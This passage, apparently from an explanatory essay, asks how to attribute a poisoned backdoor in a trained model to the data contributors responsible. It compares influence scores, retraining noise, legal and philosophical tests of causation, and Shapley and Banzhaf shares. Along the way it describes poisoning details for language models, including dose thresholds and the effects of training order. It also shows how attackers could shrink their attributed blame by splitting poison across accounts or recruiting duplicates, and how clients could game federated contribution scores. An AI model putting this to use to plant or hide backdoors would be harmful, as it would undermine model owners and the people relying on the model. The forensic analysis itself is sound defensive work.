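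Experiments compared the correction with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from simple classifiers to a small image network. They removed groups of similar examples because sums tend to fail on such groups. Accuracy was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts the groups in the right order and about 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one. For plain sums, the correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on harder tasks. The correction improved it in all six cases, by up to 0.67.

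Researchers also used the correction to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven tests, they picked 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000. Picking the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for picking at random and 66.9 for picking with the correction. The highest-scoring examples probably taught the model much the same thing.

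A correction for pairs can still miss a backdoor that needs more than two sources. Suppose five contributors supply 60 documents each, and the backdoor appears only when there are at least 250. Any four of them supply only 240, so measuring every pair on its own would reveal nothing. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns interactions among larger groups from past training runs. The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of sources, but the paper proves that redundancy and complementarity can often be described compactly even when many groups interact at once.

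### When sums work well

Summed scores still often rank groups correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested them in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing up to a quarter of the data, many of them made up of similar points. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the effects measured by retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, and Koh and colleagues note that sums tend to overestimate the effect of adding one. The sign rule predicts both errors for redundant data.

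Another test grouped sentences by the paid crowdworker who wrote them, so each group came from a real contributor. The correlation was lower but still high, at 0.77 to 0.86. The number of sentences a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the estimated and true effects had opposite signs. They concluded that sums work well because of some property of real datasets that their theory doesn't explain.

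Researchers now usually test summed scores by drawing random groups of examples, retraining several times without each group, and comparing the average effects with the sums, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes. Random groups are a favourable case for summing. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that sums already ranked random groups accurately for three image classifiers, one of them a small deep network. However, it compared the sums with a mathematical stand-in for retraining that keeps the new model close to the old one, so the sums might be less accurate when tested against full retraining.

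Choi and colleagues also split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters and found that the clusters usually affected different classes of digit. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on several classes. A total effect near zero may therefore mean that a group does nothing or that its parts cancel out. Giving the clusters separate weights made the estimated effect sizes modestly more accurate than rescaling the total did.

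Heo and colleagues found near-zero correlations, while Koh and colleagues found high ones, even though both tested groups of similar examples. Much of the difference probably comes from the models. The theory behind influence functions assumes a single best set of weights, which logistic regression has and neural networks generally do not.

These three studies measured predictions or losses on ordinary test data, not backdoors, and several contributors with the same trigger would be a much less favourable case. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that additive scores over-count near-duplicates when used to pick an influential group. Duplicates can also be underrated when scored individually. Guu and colleagues explain that influence functions split the credit among redundant examples, so a hundred examples of something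 essential could each rank below one example of something minor but unique. This would benefit attackers who repeat the same poison in many places.

Even a correct ranking of the sources may not be enough to decide which to remove. An investigator could correctly rank hospital A first, but removing A's data could still leave enough poison for a full-strength backdoor. To know whether it would, the investigator needs the size of the effect of removing A, and adding up separate effects estimates that size less well than it estimates A's rank.

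### The order of the data

So far, v(S) has depended only on which contributors take part, but the order in which their data enters training also matters. Guu and colleagues illustrate this with two examples that each halve a model's loss on some test input. If the loss starts at 100, the first example lowers it to 50 and the second lowers it to 25. Whichever example comes first gets credit for a reduction of 50 and the other for 25, although they are equally useful.

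The final loss can also depend on the order of the training examples. Suppose one example halves the loss and another lowers it by 20. Starting from 100, the loss ends at 30 if the halving comes first and at 40 if it comes second. Guu and colleagues built a simulator from steps like these, which multiply the loss or subtract from it, and used it to predict how fine-tuning runs would go. Its predictions had about twice the rank correlation of earlier methods.

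Real backdoors also depend on the order of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor if they came before the clean data, but not if they came after it. One hundred or more worked very well even at the end. More clean training beforehand raised the amount of poison needed at the end, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. Training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, whatever the original amount of poison.

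The grouping of the poisoned samples also mattered. In experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each training batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, 50 samples that arrive together may have less effect than 50 spread over the whole run.

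Suppose the four hospitals train their model on A's records first, then B's, C's and D's. Equal amounts of poison from A and D could then have quite different effects because of a training order that neither hospital chose. Shuffling all the records together removes this systematic difference, but each shuffle still produces one particular order.

### Why one retraining settles little

Two training runs on identical data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of one run as

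result of one run = average over all runs + noise

where the noise averages out to zero over many runs. For a backdoor, v(S) is the average, and a single retraining gives only the noisy value on the left.

The noise between runs can be large. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three runs that trained the same behaviour into a language model under identical settings. The behaviour's strength was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The four runs near the boundary in Pallakonda and colleagues' study differed even more.

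An invented example shows how this affects a leave-one-source-out test. Suppose each model acquires the backdoor either fully or not at all, and that it does so in 75% of runs with all contributors and 50% of runs without contributor C. C's true score is the difference, 0.25. An investigator who trains one model with all contributors and one without C will get a score of 1, 0 or −1.

| Score for C from one pair of runs | Probability |
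|---|---|
| 1 (only the full model has the backdoor) | 37.5% |
| 0 (both models have it or neither does) | 50% |
| −1 (only the model without C has it) | 12.5% |

The investigator never gets the right answer of 0.25. Half the time C seems to have no effect, and one time in eight C seems to have protected the model. The investigator would need about 28 runs with C and 28 without it for the true difference to equal two standard errors, the usual rough standard for telling an effect from chance. Testing five contributors this way would take 168 runs, 28 with everyone included and 28 leaving out each contributor in turn.

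Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing runs that share the same starting weights and order of data. *LoRIF* (2026) used this method to measure the effects of 50 single training examples on a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Even with this much averaging, the scores of one leading estimation method had a correlation of only about 0.36 with the measured effects.

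Estimates made without retraining have the same problem. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods, including influence functions, identified different training examples as influential from one run to the next, just because the data was shuffled differently. An investigator who ran such a method once might accuse a contributor whom they would clear after a second run.

An average can also hide a contributor's effect. Suppose that every run without contributor C has an attack success rate of 50%, while with C half the runs reach 100% and the other half 0%. The average is 50% in both cases, so C's score is zero even though C changes the result of every run. To capture such effects, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) estimates how data changes the whole distribution of results. It reports training examples that changed the distribution a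 great deal without necessarily changing the average.

The hospitals also want to know about the one model they have. *MAGIC* (2025) observes that standard methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, which may differ from how a particular model would have turned out with other data. It proposes holding the random choices in training fixed so that only the data changes. This answers the hospitals' question more directly, but checking the answer by retraining requires the original starting weights and data order. A builder who kept no record of them can only measure averages over new runs.

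## Is there a fact about which contributor caused the backdoor?

Even if the hospitals could remove this noise and learn the exact value of v for every set of contributors, they would still have to decide what makes a contributor a cause. The main tests in law and philosophy disagree about a case with only three contributors.

In that case, all three contributed, and the backdoor appears if A and at least one of B and C contribute. For instance, hospital A's poisoned scans might plant a backdoor only if the model also sees enough ordinary scans for contrast, and B and C might each have sent enough. Then v is 1 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for every other set.

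### Taking away one contributor

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The leave-one-source-out test applies the same idea to training. Without A there is no backdoor, so A is a cause. B and C each fail the test, because if either is removed, the other's ordinary scans still provide the contrast.

That looks right if A is the attacker. But v would be the same if B and C had sent identical poison and A were the only hospital to send ordinary scans. The but-for test would then single out the one innocent party. No test based on v alone could tell these two situations apart.

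In both situations, the but-for test also fails to count either B or C as a cause, even though there would be no backdoor if both were absent.

### Completing a sufficient set

The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker requirement in 1959, and Richard Wright later developed it into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that a condition is a cause if some set of actual conditions was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition.

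To apply this test to B, we look for a set of actual contributors that includes B and is enough to produce the backdoor. The set {A, B} is enough, but A alone isn't, so B is a cause. The set {A, C} shows the same for C, and either set shows it for A, so all three hospitals are causes. B is a cause even though A's and C's scans would have produced the backdoor without B's, because B only has to be needed within one sufficient set.

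The word "necessary" excludes contributors whose data played no part in the backdoor. If hospital D sent some unrelated dental X-rays, {A, B, D} would be enough for the backdoor, but so would {A, B}, so D isn't necessary.

The minimal sufficient sets in this example are {A, B} and {A, C}. Each produces the backdoor, but not if any member is removed. As long as extra contributions never weaken the backdoor, a contributor is a NESS cause if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and a but-for cause if it belongs to all of them. This shortcut fails when some contributions suppress the backdoor, as camouflage does, because a set that produces the backdoor by itself may not produce it once everyone else's data is added.

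The NESS test includes causes that the but-for test omits, but it can produce a very long list. If fifty hospitals had each sent enough ordinary scans, all fifty would count as causes alongside A. That list would accurately describe how the model came to have the backdoor but would be little help to someone looking for a culprit.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations. Here the variables A, B and C are 1 if the hospital contributed and 0 if it did not, and the equation is

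backdoor = A and (B or C)

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of their definition. In each, a set of contributions is a cause of the backdoor if it passes three checks:

1. The contributions and the backdoor both really happened.
2. Changing the contributions would have prevented the backdoor, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values.
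3. No smaller part of the set passes the first two checks.

The last check removes irrelevant extras. If someone drops a lit cigarette and sneezes, and a fire starts, only the cigarette counts.

The versions differ over the values at which we may hold the other variables. In the versions from 2001 and 2005, we may imagine values that differ from the real ones. To test B, we can suppose that C had not contributed. B's scans then make the difference between a backdoor and none, so B is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to C. (These versions add a condition to check 2, which requires roughly that the backdoor would still appear under the imagined change if B did contribute.)

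Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Because C did contribute, the backdoor would still have occurred without B, so B's contribution is not a cause by itself. The same reasoning applies to C's. Removing both would have prevented the backdoor, and removing only one would not, so the joint fact that B and C both contributed is a cause. B's and C's contributions are each part of that cause. A's contribution is still a cause by itself.

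The 2015 version gives two causes, {A} and {B, C}. These are the minimal sets whose removal ends the backdoor, so removing only B or only C would leave it in place. The NESS test instead starts from sets whose presence is enough to produce the backdoor.

Halpern applies the definitions to a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause under every version. If either would have been enough, each is still a cause under the older versions, but under the 2015 version only the two together are. Halpern sees merit in both answers. Only the 2015 version distinguishes the causal structures of the two fires, although it may seem natural to call the match a cause in either case. For the owner of a model with a backdoor, that difference in structure determines whether removing one contributor will help.

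The freedom to imagine other values also produced odd results in the older versions. In one of Halpern's examples, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires a separate one. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because we may imagine that B fired and C did not. Similarly, someone who uploaded half of a matched adapter pair that nobody completed could count as a cause of a backdoor that another uploader supplied whole. The 2005 version corrected this example but gave odd results in others. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2 and a third candidate gets none, even the two people who voted for the loser are causes of the victory. The 2015 version avoids both results.

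### When only one copy reaches the model

Sometimes two contributions could each have completed the backdoor, but only one did. Halpern uses a familiar example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it, yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

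The equation "the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws" doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No similar step makes Billy's throw a cause.

The same thing can happen in training. Suppose B and C sent identical scans, and a program that deletes duplicates kept B's copy and discarded C's. The model learned nothing from C's files. Yet every value of v is the same as before, because the program would have kept C's copy if B had not contributed. Once we add variables for whose copy the program used, A and B are both causes and C is not part of any cause. An investigator who knew every value of v but had no log of the deletions could not discover this.

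The choice of variables can also change the result when nothing was discarded. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The lightning and the match are then separate causes even under the 2015 definition, because each was needed for the fire to start the way it did. Halpern defends this by arguing that including such variables means we care how the fire started. By the same reasoning, B and C would each be a cause of a backdoor that the model learned from both of their scans, if we had a reason to distinguish it from one learned from either hospital's scans alone.

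### Degrees of responsibility

All of these tests give a yes-or-no answer for each set. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number based on the original version of the definition. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

They explain it with an election among 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

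In the three-hospital example, A is already decisive, so its degree is 1. B becomes decisive if C drops out, so k is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is also 1/2.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | cause | part of a cause | part of a cause |
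| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 2 here, 11/6 in the unanimous election and 6 in the close one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities either.

Degrees of responsibility are easier to interpret as a measure of how hard it would be to undo the outcome. In this example, k + 1 is the size of the smallest group that includes the contributor, would end the backdoor if removed, and has no unnecessary members. Chockler and Halpern point out a similar use in engineering, where a system can survive several failures at once if all its components have low degrees of responsibility.

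An attacker would want the same property. In the earlier dose example, where a backdoor needed 250 poisoned documents, five hospitals that sent 60 documents each would each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the five sent 70 each, the degree would be 1/2, and if twenty hospitals sent 70 each, it would fall to 1/17. Each of the twenty would have done as much as each of the five who sent 70, and their degree would be lower only because the backdoor would survive the loss of any 16 of them.

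Database researchers have used these degrees to rank causes. *Why so? or Why no?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) adapted the idea to explain why a database query returns or fails to return a particular answer. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and Moore, 2010) showed that finding the causes is fast for a common type of query. Calculating the degrees is fast for some of these queries but NP-complete for others, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. A trained model is harder to analyze because it lacks a database's explicit formula for how each answer follows from the records, so an investigator has to estimate v or retrain the model to measure it.

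### Blame and belief

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because a party can be fully responsible in their sense without having been able to know it. They define a party's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

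Suppose hospital B thought there was a 2% chance that A's scans carried this kind of poison, and was certain that C would also send ordinary scans. B's degree of blame is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. If A planted the poison and was certain that B or C would complete the backdoor, A's degree of blame is 1. If an intruder had altered A's records and A had thought there was a 1% chance of that, A's degree of blame would be 0.01, although its degree of responsibility would still be 1.

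A's actual beliefs may not be the right standard. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for the patient's death is 0 if it is measured by the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. Similarly, if A had ignored a warning about a break-in and should have put the chance at 60%, its blame would rise to 0.6. The formula doesn't specify whether to use the beliefs A had or the ones it should have had, but it shows that the dispute is over this choice.

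It also leaves out intentions, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, and this matters when attackers duplicate each other. Suppose the attackers, B and C, both send the same poison and each knows what the other is doing. Each then has a degree of blame of 1/2. With ten such attackers, each would have 1/10. Recruiting more accomplices would therefore reduce every attacker's blame, which is hard to accept.

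### Harm that people do together

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit addressed this kind of problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his cases, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. On the common view that an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it, neither shooter harmed the victim. Parfit answered that they harmed the victim together, because the victim would have lived if neither had fired. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) uses this case to test theories of harm.

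The victim would also have lived if the two shooters and Fred Astaire, who was dancing nearby, had all acted differently. Parfit excluded Astaire by adding that the group that does the harm is the smallest one that would have prevented it by acting differently.

But sometimes several groups tie for smallest. Jedenheim Edling discusses a case in which three people stand on a platform, and the weight of any two is enough to kill a hundred miners. The miners would have lived if any two of the three had stayed off, so three different pairs tie. With the five hospitals that have 70 poisoned documents each, ten pairs tie, because removing any two hospitals would end the backdoor.

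One repair counts a group as harmful if its members could together have prevented the harm and no smaller group that includes any of them could have. In the platform case, this rule identifies all three pairs as harmful. In the three-hospital case, it identifies {A} and {B, C}, the same sets as Halpern's 2015 definition. Jedenheim Edling thinks the rule is defensible but notes that some philosophers would also want to say that all three people on the platform harm the miners together. The philosopher Neil Feit's alternative allows this by combining the tied groups into a larger one.

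Parfit also wanted to explain cases in which each act has only a tiny effect. In one case, as the New Statesman retells it, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of every one of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concluded that we must judge what the torturers do together. Similarly, a thousand contributors could each raise a backdoor's success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the usual variation between training runs.

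Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), Parfit rejected this appeal to groups, writing that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He still held that the two shooters together act wrongly, in the sense that as a pair they could have brought about a better outcome. But he argued that blame belongs only to individuals and depends on what each had reason to believe. If neither shooter knew about the other, each attempted murder, and we can condemn both without settling which one caused the death. If they planned it together, each was wrong to agree, because agreeing made the other's shot more likely.

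Parfit also considers shooters who had no joint plan but each expected the other to shoot. He argues that holding back could not have made things worse and might have saved the victim, so each ought to have held back if there was even a slight chance that the other would too. He admits that this doesn't cover a shooter who was certain the other would shoot, and says that blame then depends on the shooter's motive.

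For the torturers, he prefers to say that each adds a real but imperceptible amount of pain to every victim, and that these amounts add up to a serious wrong. He distinguishes this from acts that have no effect. Adding a pint of water to a cart that supplies many thirsty people gives each of them a little more to drink, but if the cart is already full, the water overflows. The same distinction applies to poisoned data, where one contributor's share may have a small effect, or none if the others already supply enough.

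Parfit also objects that we can't define the guilty group only by what its members do, because some of their acts may have no effect. A list of everyone who submitted the poison would include a contributor whose copy the training program discarded. To exclude that contributor, we have to look at what effect each contribution had, so we are no longer relying on the group to decide who is guilty.

This reply is persuasive about blame. It explains why two attackers who send the same poison don't deserve half the blame each, and Parfit says that blame is not a fixed quantity to share out. But it doesn't answer the causal question, because Parfit sets aside the dispute over whether either shooter caused the death as morally unimportant. Anyone repairing the model can't set it aside, since removing B alone or C alone won't work. The hospitals can therefore accept that B and C jointly caused the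 backdoor and still judge each of them by what it knew and intended.

### What the hospitals must specify first

The tests give definite results for the three hospitals because the example specifies exactly what counts as a backdoor and what would have happened otherwise. With a real model, the investigator has to decide both.

The investigator must choose how high the attack success rate has to be, compared with a clean model's, for a backdoor to count as present. Suppose the rate is 95% with all three hospitals, 78% without hospital B and 5% in a clean model. B is then a but-for cause if the threshold is 80%, but not if it is 50%. The investigator must also say whether v describes the average training run or this particular model.

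The other choice is which alternative to compare with what each contributor did. Kagan (2011) points out that when we say the results would have been better had someone acted differently, we assume something about what else that person could have done. A hospital that sent poisoned scans might instead have sent clean ones, fewer poisoned ones or nothing.

In one of Halpern's examples, this changes who counts as a cause. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms is enough to kill them, A is a cause in every version of the definition, and B is not a cause in the 2015 version. In the older versions, whether B is a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or none, because B's 60 could never have made a difference. B is a cause if A could have dumped 50, because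 B's 60 would then have determined whether the fish died.

Whether a contribution counts as a cause also depends on whether we imagine deleting it or imagine that its supplier never made it. Suppose A sent ordinary scans, B created the poison, and C unknowingly passed on copies of it. Deleting B's files from the training data would leave the backdoor in place, because C's copies would remain. But if B had never made the poison, C would have had nothing to copy and there would be no backdoor. B is therefore a but-for cause in the second comparison but not in the first.

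Jedenheim Edling raises a related problem with a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One person poisons a man, who goes to a drinks machine because of the bitter taste, and a second person shoots him there. Without the poison, he would never have met the shooter, so preventing the poisoning alone would have saved him. Under Feit's account, the shooter doesn't belong to any group that harmed him. Jedenheim Edling avoids this by asking what effect the shot would have had if it had happened without the poisoning. To assess C's copies, an investigator can ask what effect they would have had if they had existed without B's files.

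Once the hospitals have made these choices, there is a fact about which sets of contributors were enough to create the backdoor and which removals would have prevented it. Whether that fact identifies a single contributor depends on how the contributions combine. The table assumes that extra contributions never weaken the backdoor.

| The backdoor needs | Minimal sufficient sets | Removals that end it, with no member to spare | But-for causes |
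|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} | A |
| A and B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | A and B |
| A or B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | none |
| A, and B or C | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A}, {B, C} | A |
| any two of A, B and C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | none |

One contributor caused the backdoor alone only in the first row. In the fourth, A is the only contributor whose removal would be enough to prevent the backdoor, so someone could reasonably call A "the one responsible". But A could not have produced the backdoor alone, and may be the hospital that sent only ordinary scans. In the other three rows, the contributors play symmetrical parts, so any rule that singled one out would have to rely on something other than v, such as who wrote the poison or who knew about it.

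## Can blame be divided into fair shares?

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. Applied to a backdoor, it gives every contributor a share, even when no single contributor caused it. These shares can help divide a repair bill, but they are poor evidence of guilt, partly because very different backdoors can produce the same shares.

### Averaging over the order of joining

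The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that he designed it to divide a financial surplus among the producers who created the surplus together, and that other researchers later used the method to divide responsibility.

The Shapley value is based on a hypothetical in which contributors join one at a time and the builder retrains the model after each arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in v when it joins, taken over all possible orders. In the example where the backdoor needs hospital A and at least one of B and C, there are six orders.

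| Order of joining | Hospital that completes the backdoor |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the backdoor in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C each get 1/6. These shares add up to 1, unlike the three hospitals' degrees of responsibility.

With n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φᵢ = (m₀ + m₁ + … + mₙ₋₁) / n

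where mₖ is the average effect of adding i to a set of k other contributors. The leave-one-source-out score is the last term alone, mₙ₋₁.

Shapley's rule is the only one with four properties, which Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) set out in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*:

- Null player: a contributor that never changes v, whatever the others supply, gets nothing. A hospital that sent only unrelated dental X-rays would have a share of 0.
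- Symmetry: two contributors that make the same difference to every set of others get equal shares, however large or well known they are.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two measures, each share is the sum of the shares under the two measures. The hospitals could therefore calculate shares for each triggered test scan separately and average them.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole of v(N). If a clean model already has some success rate on triggered inputs, the hospitals subtract that first.

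### Equal shares in opposite cases

Blame can be divided by how often each contributor completes the backdoor across all the orders in which they could join. If the backdoor needs both A and B, the last to join completes it, and if either is enough, the first does. Each contributor is first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so each gets a share of 1/2 in both cases. But removing one contributor ends the backdoor only if it needs both.

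The interaction between A and B distinguishes the two cases. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are needed and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either alone is enough.

A pair's interaction can depend on who else is present, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over the possible sets of other contributors, giving each set size equal weight. For hospitals B and C, the interaction is 0 without A and −1 with A, so the index is −1/2. For A and B, the interaction is +1 without C and 0 with C, so the index is +1/2. The signs show that B and C can replace each other and that A works together with either.

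In the dose example, five contributors who each supply 60 poisoned documents get 1/5 of the blame each, and so do five who each supply 70, because the contributors in each group are interchangeable. The index for every pair is +1/4 at the lower dose and 0 at the higher one. At the higher dose, the backdoor needs four contributors, so two of them complement each other when exactly two others are present and duplicate each other when all three others are. These effects cancel in the average, so an index of 0 does not mean that the contributors act independently.

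### Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) brought Shapley's method to machine learning under the name Data Shapley. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to pay people fairly for their data, so their v was usually the accuracy of the trained model. In one experiment, they calculated shares for 22 British health centres whose patient records trained a model to predict cancer. The results show that a centre can get a negative share without having done anything wrong. Nottingham's share was clearly negative for colon cancer, and Ghorbani and Zou suggest that its patients differed from the general population. Elsewhere, age was the strongest predictor of a diagnosis, but in Nottingham, patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age.

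The main alternative is the Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power. It averages a contributor's effect over every set of other contributors, with equal weight for each set instead of each size of set. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proposed it for training data. The Banzhaf value has the first three properties but not efficiency, so the contributors' values need not add up to v(N).

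| What the backdoor needs | Leave-one-source-out score | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A or B | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A, and B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| all five contributors (60 documents each) | 1 each | 1/5 each | 1/16 each |
| any four of five (70 documents each) | 0 each | 1/5 each | 1/4 each |

Wang and Jia preferred the Banzhaf value because training is noisy. They valued 20 photographs in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The rank correlation between runs averaged about 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, so the rankings were close to random. They then proved that, among all the rules with the first three properties, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in v without reversing the order of two clearly different data points. With ten contributors,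 each contributor's Shapley value gives a weight of 1/10 to the comparison between a model trained on that contributor's data alone and an untrained model, while the Banzhaf value gives each comparison a weight of 1/512.

A hospital's whole set of poisoned scans should have a much larger effect than one photograph, so the hospital's share of the blame should be more stable. Noise would still matter when the amount of poisoned data is close to the minimum needed for a backdoor to work.

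Newer work has found other sources of instability. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) deals with shares that vary because a provider could have sent a different sample of its data. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that noise in the test examples sharply reduced the number of training examples with positive values. According to *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026), protecting privacy by hiding whether any one data point was used would require so much added noise that it would probably overwhelm the Data Shapley values.

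### The cost of exact shares

Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values require v for every set of contributors, or 1,024 sets for ten contributors and 1,048,576 for twenty. Leave-one-source-out scores for ten contributors need only 11 models. If each set needed 28 training runs to average out the noise, as in the earlier example, exact shares for ten contributors would take 28,672 runs. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) points out that in federated training, each of these runs means repeating the entire process with a different set of clients.

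Merged adapters are again an exception, because combining them is cheap and the main cost is testing the 1,024 combinations.

For everything else, researchers estimate the shares. Ghorbani and Zou draw random orders of joining and average the changes in v. Suppose twenty contributors each supply the same amount of poison and the backdoor appears at a sharp threshold, so each has a true share of 5%. Averaging over a hundred random orders would estimate that share with a standard error of about 2 percentage points and require at most about 1,900 models. That is far fewer than a million, but still a lot to train for a rough estimate.

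A second shortcut is riskier for backdoors. As *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes it, the program stops working through an order once additional data has a negligible effect and counts the remaining effects as zero. This makes sense for accuracy, which usually improves less and less as data accumulates. But in the dose example, the first three contributors in any order have no effect, so a program that stopped there would miss the backdoor. Ghorbani and Zou's own version avoids this by stopping only when v is close to its value for the full dataset, but it has trouble with camouflage. If the full dataset has no backdoor because one contributor's data suppresses another's poison, v for the full dataset equals v for no data. The program then stops before adding any data and gives both contributors zero, although their exact shares are −1/2 for the contributor who suppresses the poison and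 +1/2 for the one who supplies it.

Federated systems can also score contributions without retraining by combining the saved updates from each round in different ways, though secure aggregation would rule this out. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that such scores changed substantially with the method the server used to combine updates, even when every client was honest. They also built attacks in which a client alters its update to raise its own score or lower a chosen rival's.

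### Splitting one party into several accounts

Shapley shares depend on how many accounts a party uses. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which a result needs both A and B, and each gets 1/2. If A divides its data between two accounts and the result needs all three accounts, each account gets 1/3 and A's total rises to 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent people from gaining by splitting their data between accounts.

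In a test with eight data providers, one provider increased its total payment by 60% when it split into three accounts, and by 74% when it also submitted copies of its data.

This research concerns payments, where everyone wants a larger share. An attacker wants a smaller share of the blame, and can also get that by splitting into several accounts. Suppose A and B each supply 250 poisoned documents, and 250 are enough for the backdoor, so each has a share of 1/2. If A divides its documents equally among several accounts, those accounts complete the backdoor only in orders where all of them join before B, which lowers A's total share.

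| Accounts A uses | A's total share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 |

Nothing about the data has changed, and B may be a hospital that unknowingly passed on copies of A's poison.

The Banzhaf value doesn't solve this. When a result needs both parties, A's Banzhaf total stays at 1/2 if A splits into two accounts and falls to 3/8 if A splits into three. A lower total discourages splitting when the shares determine payment, but it would encourage splitting when they determine blame.

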